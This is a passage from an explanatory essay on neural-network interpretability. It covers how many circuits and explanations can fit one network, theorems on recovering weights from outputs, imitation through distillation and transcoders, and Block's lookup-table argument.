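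He and colleagues also compared three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on naming a country's capital. All three were at least 99.9 per cent accurate. The models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed three heads, and the one with 1.5 billion needed two. These head counts have a statistical guarantee. For each of the two models that needed three heads, establishing it took more than 100,000 swaps, nearly all of them to rule out pairs of heads.

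However, two networks can use different numbers of heads and still follow the same algorithm. Suppose one network keeps its running result in a single unit, while another keeps three copies and uses the majority value. The smallest successful swap involves one unit in the first network and two in the second, even if both update the result by the same rule. Networks with circuits of the same size could also use different rules. In the name task, the swap is made only at the last word, so it shows which heads carry the answer there, but not how earlier parts of the model identified the repeated name. The results are good evidence that equally accurate networks distribute information differently, but weaker evidence that they compute it differently.

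### Thousands of explanations for one network

In each of the six models in the table, only one set of the minimum size passed at 90 per cent. The result is unique because only the smallest passing sets were considered. Méloux and colleagues instead counted every explanation they could find, whatever its size, and showed that several explanations of a tiny XOR network can pass the usual tests.

The XOR network described earlier contained 85 circuits that worked without error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The two candidate algorithms were chosen from 56 logical formulas for XOR that seemed possible in a network of this depth. Together, they matched the network perfectly in 159 different ways.

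When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation from the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one from the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less of the network unused.

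Counts like these partly reflect what the researchers accepted as an explanation. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when both its inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit looks like an OR gate if any activity above 0.5 counts as "on", and like an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. The later units rule out some of these readings, but often several remain. It is simpler to say that the unit adds its inputs, but a search limited to logic gates can't find that description. Including more kinds of operation in the search might remove some of the ambiguity, but it would also allow new explanations.

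This wouldn't remove the multiple circuits, which Méloux and colleagues also found in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network must have at least 3,209. No one can list all the circuits in a large language model, but researchers can check whether their conclusions depend on how they did the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of the analysts' choices and concluded that evidence about circuits does not hold up when analysts make other reasonable choices.

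### Do several explanations matter?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) disputes the assumption that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. It recommends explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of the same thing for different purposes. One way of dividing a network might be best for controlling its outputs, and another for understanding how it will handle new inputs.

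The idea that different descriptions serve different purposes is a good answer to the dispute about Clock and Pizza, because someone who wants to know why networks learn several frequencies needs a different description from someone who wants to know which sums will fail when a circle is missing. It is less convincing for the XOR networks, where Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the type of explanation fixed. "This unit is an AND gate" and "this unit is an OR gate" are both meant to explain how the same network computes XOR.

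Explanations that pass the usual tests may still disagree about an intervention that nobody has tried, and then at most one of them can be right about it. Having several explanations is therefore useful if it leads someone to look for such an intervention. If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention, a pluralist could argue that they are equally good. Méloux and colleagues mention the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions.

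### Comparing networks without explaining them

Researchers may be able to tell whether two networks work the same way without first explaining how either one works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can check every network, so the researchers use a score they call congruity. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, assuming that this leaves the interpretation unchanged. They then measure how closely a linear transformation can turn one model's internal activity into another's, and check whether a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model. The score is 0 if it is closer to its own variant every time, and 1 if this happens only half the time,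 as it should when the two models are interchangeable.

Sun and Toneva first tested the score on transformers whose workings they already knew. They hand-coded six ways for a transformer to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same method had high scores. The sorting methods averaged 0.43 as a group but 0.01 against the counting methods, so the score also seems to reflect how similar two different methods are.

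The researchers then applied the method to the name task in GPT-2 models and in Pythia, another family of language models. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. The average scores agree with those studies: they were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one with the same interpretation.

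The language-model result is weaker evidence than the hand-coded one. Models in one family share most of their training data and much of their design, so their internal activity could be similar even if they solved the task differently. Sun and Toneva also had to know which components lay outside the circuit to make the variants, and they took this from the earlier studies. Clock and Pizza networks would be a stricter test, because researchers can train both on the same sums with almost the same design. Scoring these networks would also show whether the method treats two versions of McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm as one interpretation or two.

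## Networks reconstructed from their outputs: when function fixes the weights

Networks that give the same answers can work differently inside. But mathematicians have proved that, for some kinds of network and under certain conditions, two networks with identical outputs must have the same weights, apart from a few changes that don't affect the outputs. Researchers have also recovered the weights of small networks by feeding in numbers and reading the results. No other case gives better grounds for thinking that someone can learn a mechanism from outside, although the observer has to know a good deal about the network beforehand.

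### Reading weights off a graph

The simplest examples use ReLU units (short for "rectified linear unit"). A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant called the bias. If the result is positive, the unit outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero:

$$\text{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A unit with one input has a graph with two straight pieces, a flat one where the unit is off and a sloping one where it is on. Weighted sums of straight pieces are also straight, so a network of these units is piecewise linear. Its graph can bend only where some unit switches on or off.

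Suppose a sealed box contains a network with one input, one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and one output, and an observer takes seven measurements.

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The slope is 0 up to an input of 1, then 2 up to an input of 4, and then −1. The bends at 1 and 4 give the thresholds of the two units. When a unit switches on, it changes the slope by the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. The slope rises by 2 at the first bend and falls by 3 at the second, so this network fits:

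$$f(x) = 2\,\text{relu}(x-1) - 3\,\text{relu}(x-4)$$

A unit with a negative incoming weight would be active to the left of its threshold and switch off at the bend. Neither unit can have a negative incoming weight here, because the graph is flat at its left end. The slope there would be −2 if only the first unit were active, 3 if only the second were, and 1 if both were.

### What the outputs leave open

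The observer can't tell whether the first unit computes 2·relu(*x* − 1) or relu(2*x* − 2), because these are equal for every *x*. In any ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. This scaling symmetry works like the toy rule for crab conductances, in which only the product of two numbers mattered. The output also stays the same if units in a layer swap places along with their connections, which is called permutation symmetry.

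The box's seven parameters are two incoming weights, two biases, two outgoing weights and an output bias. The outputs determine only five numbers: two thresholds, two changes of slope and the overall height of the graph. Scaling therefore leaves one number per hidden unit undetermined.

Every ReLU network has these two symmetries. Some also have others, which mathematicians call hidden symmetries. One source is a unit that never switches on. The outputs of first-layer ReLU units are never negative, so a second-layer unit with negative incoming weights and a negative bias stays off whatever the input, and changing its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

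Hidden symmetries can also occur when every unit is in use:

$$\text{relu}(x-1) + \text{relu}(4-x) = \text{relu}(1-x) + \text{relu}(x-4) + 3$$

Each side describes a network with two units, and the output of both networks bends at inputs 1 and 4. Between those inputs, both units are on in the left-hand network and both are off in the right-hand one. Recording either unit would distinguish the networks, but no measurement of the output can. The networks differ by more than the labels on their units, because their units are on for different inputs.

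### The uniqueness theorems

The first theorems concerned networks whose units use the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Negating tanh's input negates its output, so flipping the sign of a unit's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. These networks have this sign symmetry instead of a scaling symmetry. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that in a tanh network with one hidden layer and no removable units, the outputs determine the weights except for these sign changes and the order of the units.

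In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel extended the result to any number of layers, and Fefferman (1994) published the full proof in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. They imagined an unknown network in a black box that an observer could test with any input. In principle, the observer could then work out the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and every weight, up to the same symmetries.

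The theorem compares two networks in which all weights and biases are non-zero and the biases within a layer differ in absolute value. In each network, the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit must also not equal a fraction whose denominator is below a stated limit. Nearly every choice of weights and biases meets these conditions. The rule about biases excludes, for example, two units with identical incoming weights and biases, since only the sum of their outgoing weights would affect the output.

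The proof treats the input as a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. For a single input *t*, a first-layer unit with weight *w* and bias θ computes tanh((*wt* + θ)/2), which becomes infinite at the points

$$t = \frac{(2m+1)\pi i - \theta}{w}, \qquad m = 0, \pm1, \pm2, \dots$$

These points, called poles, form an evenly spaced row. The spacing gives the size of *w*, and the position of the row then gives the size of θ. The poles of each second-layer unit accumulate around every first-layer pole, those of each third-layer unit around every second-layer pole, and so on. The number of levels of accumulation gives the number of layers, and the detailed pattern at each level gives the weights.

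This doesn't provide a practical method, because an experimenter can only use real inputs. The outputs for real inputs do determine the outputs for complex ones, but calculating them from measured data greatly magnifies any error.

ReLU networks have no such poles, and hidden symmetries weaken the general result. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) considers networks in which no layer is wider than the one before. For each suitable architecture, it constructs a network whose function determines its weights up to scaling and permutation. This proves that such networks exist, but not that a typical trained network is one of them.

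Hidden symmetries seem to be common in some architectures. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved that networks without them exist whenever no layer is narrower than the input. In their experiments on networks with random starting weights, the estimated chance of having no hidden symmetries fell towards 0 as the networks became deeper, and rose towards 1 as the layers and the input became wider.

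*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, May 2026) removed most of the restrictions on architecture. If the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, some networks are identifiable, with no hidden symmetries, and they remain so under any sufficiently small change to their weights. The paper also showed that the largest number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. The two-unit box is too narrow for the theorem but follows the same count, 7 − 2 = 5.

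Unlike merging indistinguishable states in Moore's machines, removing unnecessary units from a ReLU network doesn't always make it unique. The two networks that bend at 1 and 4 are different, yet both are as small as possible, since one unit can't produce two bends. The problem is worse in deeper networks. Grillo and Montúfar found some with no removable unit whose weights can still be varied continuously, in ways other than scaling, without changing the function.

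The answer is simpler for units that use certain polynomials. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proved special cases but left the general result dependent on a conjecture. In October, *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) settled the question for networks without biases and nearly every polynomial of high enough degree. In these networks, the outputs fix the weights, up to the order of the units, exactly when no unit is inactive or duplicates another. The degree must be at least 10*D*² − 9*D* + 4, where *D* is the width of the widest layer before the output. For a width of ten, that is 914, far higher than engineers normally use.

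### Following the bends

A uniqueness theorem doesn't provide a way to find the weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) presents an algorithm that recovers them from chosen inputs and the resulting outputs. (Konrad Kording had earlier co-written the study of the 6502.) The algorithm assumes a fully connected ReLU network, but doesn't require the number of layers or units to be known in advance.

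With two or more inputs, a unit switches on or off along a boundary. For a first-layer unit, this boundary is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. For later units, the boundary bends. Suppose two first-layer units compute *a* = relu(*x*) and *b* = relu(*y*), and a second-layer unit computes relu(2*a* + *b* − 3). Its boundary is the set of inputs where 2*a* + *b* = 3.

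| Region | First-layer units that are on | Boundary of the second-layer unit |
|---|---|---|
| *x* negative, *y* positive | *b* | horizontal line *y* = 3 |
| *x* and *y* positive | *a* and *b* | sloping line 2*x* + *y* = 3 |
| *x* positive, *y* negative | *a* | vertical line *x* = 1.5 |

The boundary bends at *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, where the first-layer units switch. The slope of the middle piece is −2, so the weight from *a* is twice the weight from *b*. Rolnick and Kording proved that, with negligible exceptions, a boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, and nowhere else. If two boundaries cross and only one bends, the unit whose boundary bends must be in the later layer.

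The algorithm first chooses lines through input space. It compares the slope of the output between neighbouring points on each line and tests more points wherever the slope changes, to locate the bend. It then finds other bends nearby and fits a hyperplane through them. To check whether the boundary is straight, it tests distant points on the same hyperplane. If the output bends there too, the boundary belongs to a first-layer unit, and the equation of the hyperplane gives the unit's weights and bias, except for their scale and overall sign.

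To calculate the next layer's weights, the algorithm follows each remaining boundary until it crosses the first layer's boundaries and measures how much it bends. Comparing the effects of first-layer units in different regions also determines their signs. The same steps can then recover further layers.

An experimenter working from outside cannot freely set the first layer's outputs, because that requires finding an input that produces them, and ReLU networks are hard to invert. With access to the inside, the experimenter could set those outputs directly, treat them as a new set of inputs and repeat the original method, which would avoid much of this work.

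The algorithm is guaranteed to work only if every boundary is in one piece, the boundaries of any two connected units cross, and every boundary visibly affects the output. If two connected units are never on together, for example, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect anything the observer can measure. Some failures of these conditions therefore reflect real symmetries of the network, which no algorithm could overcome.

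Rolnick and Kording recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Some networks had random weights, and others were trained either to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points or to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. The layers were small, with ten units in each except the one whose width they varied.

Rolnick and Kording compared the estimates with the true weights and biases, allowing for scaling and permutation, and reported "extremely high accuracy". The algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights but recovered the others correctly. The number of tests needed for the first layer grew in proportion to its number of units. These results are strong evidence that the method works on small networks, including trained ones. They don't show how much of a large, deep network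 it could recover, and the experiments on hidden symmetries suggest that depth could be a problem.

### Why equally accurate networks can still differ

The uniqueness theorems require exact agreement on a continuous range of inputs, though not always on every possible input. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which agreement on a chosen region is enough. That region still contains infinitely many points, while an accuracy test uses a finite list.

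The two-unit box shows why this matters. Someone could add three more units that together compute

$$10\,\text{relu}(x-2.4) - 20\,\text{relu}(x-2.5) + 10\,\text{relu}(x-2.6)$$

This is a narrow spike that rises to 1 at *x* = 2.5 and is zero below 2.4 and above 2.6. All seven measurements would stay the same, even though the box would now have five hidden units. A similar spike could be added between any other pair of test points, so no finite list of inputs can rule out every larger network.

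If the observer knows that the box has only two hidden units in one layer, they can rule out the spike. The outputs at 0, 2, 3, 5 and 6 are then enough to determine all five numbers. As in Moore's finite test of a machine with a limited number of states, the observer must already know something about the box's structure that the data can't show.

Networks trained on the same task are usually far less constrained than this. Adding two numbers modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible input pairs, and a network succeeds if it gives the right answer the highest score. Clock and Pizza networks produce the same answers but different scores, so the theorems allow them to have different weights. The small recurrent networks that compute whether the number of 1s is odd receive only 0s and 1s. An input of 0.5 might distinguish two of them, but the task defines no correct answer for it, and training does not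 push the networks toward the same output.

Exact outputs matter even if the observer can choose any input. Rolnick and Kording's algorithm detects small changes in slope, and they acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs can defeat it. They hope such methods will eventually help neuroscientists, but real neurons respond variably. Many neural circuits, including the fly's compass, are also recurrent, while the theorems described here cover only networks in which signals move forwards.

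The observer also has to know what kind of unit is inside. For example, relu(*x* − 1) equals (*x* − 1 + |*x* − 1|)/2. Given suitable connections, a box built from units that compute absolute values could therefore reproduce any ReLU network exactly. The observer could not tell from the output which kind of unit the box used. Ashby's wheel and electrical circuit were indistinguishable for a similar reason. The theorems avoid this problem by comparing only networks built from the same kind of unit.

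Even the number of layers can be ambiguous, since relu(relu(*x*) − 1) is the same function as relu(*x* − 1). But Grillo and Montúfar show that outputs can sometimes contain evidence of depth. For most architectures, some networks compute functions that no shallower network can reproduce, however wide it is, unless its weights are exceptional.

### Weights without an explanation

If the conditions hold, an observer can work out a set of weights for a closed network without access to its inside. These weights predict the network's output, or the effect of removing a unit, as well as the originals do. Like the 6502's wiring diagram, they are enough to build a working copy but not to explain how it works.

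The scaling symmetry also limits what individual weights mean. A unit with large incoming weights isn't necessarily important, because those weights could be made a hundred times smaller if the outgoing weights compensated. Explaining the network requires identifying quantities that such changes don't affect, such as a unit's threshold or its total effect on the output, and then describing what they achieve in combination. Even then, more than one explanation may pass the usual tests, as with the small XOR networks.

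## Copies trained to imitate: matching outputs without matching internals

The uniqueness theorems require two networks to agree exactly, but in practice people usually copy a network by training a second one on the first one's outputs until their outputs nearly match. This training changes the copy's weights only to reduce the error, so nothing directly pushes the copy to work the way the original does.

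### Two drawings of a skull

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and received their mutated offspring. A small neural network drew each image by computing each pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. The networks started small, and mutations could change their weights or add units and connections. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent led to a recognisable skull.

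In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to draw the same skull. To build it, they rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same computation, then kept the architecture but replaced the weights with random ones. They trained it with gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. After 100,000 steps on all the pixels of a 256-by-256 image, the two networks' skulls looked the same.

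Because the input is only a position, researchers can also draw each hidden unit's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The hidden units of the trained network show irregular patches, with no symmetry until the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues also intervened by gradually raising and lowering one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how wide the mouth was open and another made the skull wink. Changing a weight this way in the trained network distorted the whole skull and nearly always broke its symmetry.

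The trained network's organisation is called a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate pieces of the network handle a single regularity, such as the symmetry of a face. "Entangled" means that one piece affects several things that should be independent. The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation.

A much smaller function shows the difference. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) uses the absolute value |*x*|, whose graph is a symmetric V. The three formulas below all give |*x*| when the weight *k* is 1.

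| Organisation | Formula | Steepness of left arm at *k* = 1.2 | Steepness of right arm at *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | *k*·(relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*)) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fractured | *k*·relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Entangled | 2·relu(*x*) − *k*·*x* | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Measuring the output at *k* = 1 cannot distinguish the three, but changing *k* slightly can. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured entangled representations in similar terms, as a case where models agree on everything observed but can differ under intervention.

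### How far the skull generalises

Even the unified formula contains weights that affect only one arm, such as the one inside relu(−*x*), so a fair comparison needs many sweeps. Kumar and colleagues published all their sweeps, and say that the printed examples show each network at its best but are also typical of most of its weights. But they judged the results mainly by eye, and a numerical measure of fracture would make the claim easier to test.

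The researchers answer two technical objections. The first is that meaningful features might be spread over combinations of units, so looking at single units or weights would miss them. But the trained network still looked disorganised when they recombined its units mathematically, and moving many weights at once in random directions still gave incoherent changes. The second is that the evolved network's unusual mixture of units, including sines and bell curves, might have suited gradient descent badly. But ordinary ReLU networks trained on the same pictures showed the same disorder.

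The cause of the difference is harder to establish. The evolved skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they resembled a face, and Kumar and colleagues think this order of discovery mattered. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm but gave it Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks were larger than the originals, so evolution alone doesn't guarantee a tidy network.

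Gradient descent can also produce a network with tidy internals. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a network to draw a Picbreeder butterfly and also rewarded it for activity patterns that an auxiliary network could compress. The butterfly looked almost the same as one from ordinary training, but the hidden units were more regular. The best version of this method also cut the training needed to solve unseen problems in division modulo 97 by a factor of about twelve.

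We do not yet know whether large language models are fractured. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, and they take this as clear evidence that the model has separate procedures for adding. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a model with a single adding procedure would also fail if it took the wrong numbers from the sentence about birds.

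GPT-4 answers both questions correctly. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, this could mean that its adding procedures have merged or that more training data has covered the gaps between them.

Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained networks on part of their input range and measured how much their outputs worsened on the rest. Unified networks forgot substantially less than conventionally trained ones, provided that the new pattern suited their organisation and wasn't too large a change.

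### Students and teachers

Engineers often copy a large network, the teacher, into a smaller and cheaper one, the student. In this process, called distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. If *z*<sub>i</sub> is a network's score for answer *i*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the temperature *T* controls how evenly the probability is spread. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give 87, 12 and 2 per cent at *T* = 1, but 67, 24 and 9 per cent at *T* = 2. A higher temperature therefore gives the student more information about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. Training minimises the average over many inputs of

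$$L = \sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}}\log\frac{p_i^{\text{teacher}}}{p_i^{\text{student}}}$$

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Nothing in it refers to the inside of either network.

Students often fail to match their teachers' outputs. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) cite a 2021 finding by Stanton and colleagues that this can happen even when the student is large enough to match the teacher's probabilities, because the training problem is hard to solve.

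Haskins and Adams compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it. Both models could continue a series of numbers scattered through a text. The researchers disabled attention heads one at a time and measured how far each model's preference for the right number fell.

| Role of the head | Teacher | Fall in teacher | Student | Fall in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
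| Detects the numbers | layer 4, head 4 | 33% | layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
| Moves them to the last word | layer 7, head 11 | 42% | layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Helps find the next number | layer 9, head 1 | 35% | layer 4, head 1 | 78% |

The student has heads with the same roles as three of the teacher's heads, but it depends on each of them far more than the teacher does. It has no counterpart to a fourth teacher head, which detects repeated items, and one of its later layers does work that the teacher divides between two layers.

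The roles probably match because DistilGPT-2 inherited these three heads from its teacher. Its makers started it with weights copied from about half of the teacher's layers. The head numbers in the table support this explanation. Heads within a layer can swap places without affecting the output, so a student that had built these heads from scratch would put them all in the teacher's positions only about once in 1,700 attempts.

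In *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), Faumi and Sumanathilaka asked a teacher model and its student to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The student was right 87.3 per cent of the time and the teacher 94.0 per cent. Head 1 in the student's layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as head 1 in the teacher's layer 9. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved the mechanism to a new layer, but here too, copied weights could produce the same match.

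The teacher scored 94.8 per cent at choosing the name that isn't repeated, while the student scored 35.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing. None of the student's heads did the job of the teacher's heads that pick out the right name. The student had lost the behaviour as well, so this isn't a case of two mechanisms producing the same behaviour. Yet when the two models' internal activity was compared layer by layer on short stories, the average similarity (CKA) was 0.92. So a student can be very similar to its teacher overall and still lack a particular circuit.

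Haskins and Adams propose a score for comparing circuits that has a similar weakness. They match each teacher component with the most similar student component, multiply the pair's similarity by how closely their relative importance agrees, and average the results. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.92 on the name task, although the published averages imply that the student preferred the wrong name there too. Components that matter little in both models can raise the score, because their importance is almost the same.

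### Replacement models

Interpretability researchers also make copies in order to read them. Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a layer hard to follow. A transcoder is a substitute for one layer, with units called features that are meant to be easier to interpret. It receives the layer's input *x* and learns to predict its output *y*:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{relu}(W_{\text{in}}x+b)+c, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda S$$

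The *W*s are weights, and *b* and *c* are biases. The penalty *S* grows with the activity of the features, so training favours explanations that use only a few features at a time, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied the method to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing* built a replacement model, in which transcoders stand in for all such layers of an 18-layer language model. Researchers can use it to draw a graph of the steps that lead from a prompt to an answer. The graph describes the replacement, so it explains the original only if both models compute the answer in the same way, a property called mechanistic faithfulness.

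In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note he describes as preliminary, Olah (2025) shows how a transcoder can fail to match the internals of the layer it imitates. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two ReLU units per number. A transcoder trained on random lists found almost exactly the same units. Olah then made about 5 per cent of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature, absent from the original layer, that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once.

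The sparsity penalty explains the shortcut, because a faithful transcoder needs three active features for the repeated list, while the memorising one needs only one. A simplified version of that one feature adds relu(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> − 2) to each of the first three outputs. For inputs of 1, 1, 1, it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If the first input falls to 0.9, the original gives 0.9, 1, 1, but this feature alone gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9.

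Olah's proposed remedy is to match derivatives as well as outputs. A layer's derivatives form a table of sensitivities called the Jacobian, like the one that exposed the false connections in the zebrafish models. For the first three numbers, near the repeated list, the two tables are

$$J_{\text{original}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

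Calculating whole Jacobians (tables of derivatives) would take too much computation for a large model, so the method moves the input slightly in random directions and penalises differences in how the outputs respond. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature but left some others slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder might reduce the penalty without matching the mechanism, by using features that are barely active but have large derivatives. He also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where units shared between features blur the Jacobian.

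Matching derivatives has another limit, because derivatives still describe only how a layer's outputs depend on its inputs. For example, the two ReLU networks that both bend at 1 and 4 have the same derivative wherever it exists, although their units are on for different inputs. Matching derivatives makes a copy behave correctly near its training examples, which rules out many shortcuts, but the copy can still use a different mechanism.

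Replacing several layers creates more room for error. *Circuit Tracing* uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute directly to the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy model with known logic to show that such transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps. Suppose one layer computes *p* = *a* AND *b*, and the next computes *q* = *p* AND *c*. A single early feature, relu(*a* + *b* + *c* − 2), can supply *q* directly. The outputs always agree, but the graph would omit the step from *p* to *q*.

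Nobody knows the true mechanism of a real language model, so researchers test such graphs by perturbing the original model. They strengthen or suppress a feature's activity and check whether later activity and the final answer change as the graph predicts. In the logic example, suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1. Forcing *c* to 0 makes *q* 0 in both versions, so the replacement passes that test, but forcing *p* to 0 makes *q* 0 in the original and leaves it at 1 in the replacement. A successful perturbation test therefore supports the link it tested, but other links could still be wrong.

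### What would make a copy share the mechanism

A shared architecture isn't enough to make a copy's internals match the original's, since the two skull networks had the same architecture and still differed inside. Better imitation wouldn't be enough either, because people can construct networks with different wiring and exactly the same outputs. Shared starting weights seem to help, judging by the heads that DistilGPT-2 kept, but they didn't preserve the circuit for the name task. Training a student on the same outputs, but starting from random weights, would show how much the inherited weights contributed.

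Another approach is to train the copy to match the original's internal activity. Lehman and Stanley trained fresh networks to match unified networks in this way, and the copies forgot less. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) aligns selected attention heads in a one-billion-parameter student with their counterparts in an eight-billion-parameter teacher. Matching activity narrows down how the copy might work inside, but models fitted to brain recordings can reproduce activity with the wrong connections, and a copy of a network could do the same.

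Matched responses to interventions are the strongest evidence that two networks share a mechanism. If their parts correspond, and every intervention on those parts has the same effect in both, the networks share a mechanism at that level of detail, even if the parts differ inside. Testing every intervention is rarely possible. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and intervening on any of these could have a different effect for each input. Researchers have to test a sample of interventions, and a copy trained to match the original on that sample could still respond differently to an intervention outside it.

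## A recurrent network and its feed-forward twin: what behaviour cannot show

A copy trained on another network's outputs will usually differ from it on some input that nobody tried. Other copies match the original on every input by design. The crudest is a list of all possible inputs with the original's output beside each one.

### Block's lookup table

The computer scientist John McCarthy mentioned such a list in 1956, and the philosopher Ned Block worked out its implications in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for up to an hour. Its programmers list every string of sentences that two parties could type in that time, and keep the strings in which the second party's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the sentence that comes next.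 After the person replies, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

The machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Philosophers still argue about that verdict, but looking up a reply is a different process from thinking of one, and no hour-long conversation would reveal the difference. When a network has been tested on a finite list of inputs, one more test might distinguish it from a rival, but even the results of every possible test would not show how Block's machine produces its answers.

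The obvious reply is that nobody could build it. A table for a system with only 100 binary inputs needs 2<sup>100</sup> entries, about 10<sup>30</sup>. At one carbon atom per entry, the table would weigh about 25 tonnes. Machine A, which reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd, handles all of those inputs with a single stored bit. For an hour's conversation, Block discusses an estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

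Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. Anyone who amends the definition to exclude systems that need impossibly large memories has accepted his point that what happens inside matters.

Someone studying a real system, though, can use the table's size to rule it out, because a box that fits on a desk can't contain 10<sup>30</sup> entries. This limit on size is a structural prior, like the limit on the number of states that makes Moore's machines testable. Many other candidates remain. Block himself describes one, a computer that imitates a person by calculating the changes in all their neurons. Its memory needn't grow with the length of the conversation.

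### Unrolling a loop

A much smaller copy is available if the original is a recurrent network. The rule of such a network can be written as

$$h_t = f(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t)$$

where *h*<sub>t</sub> is the activity of all the units at step *t*, *x*<sub>t</sub> is the input, *W* and *U* are weights, and *f* is a fixed function. Applying the rule three times gives

$$h_3 = f(Wf(Wf(Wh_0 + Ux_1) + Ux_2) + Ux_3)$$

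An engineer can build this expression as three layers, one for each *f*. Every layer has the same weights, takes the activity of the layer before it, and receives its own input. Signals move only forwards, and the result is exactly the same as the recurrent network's.

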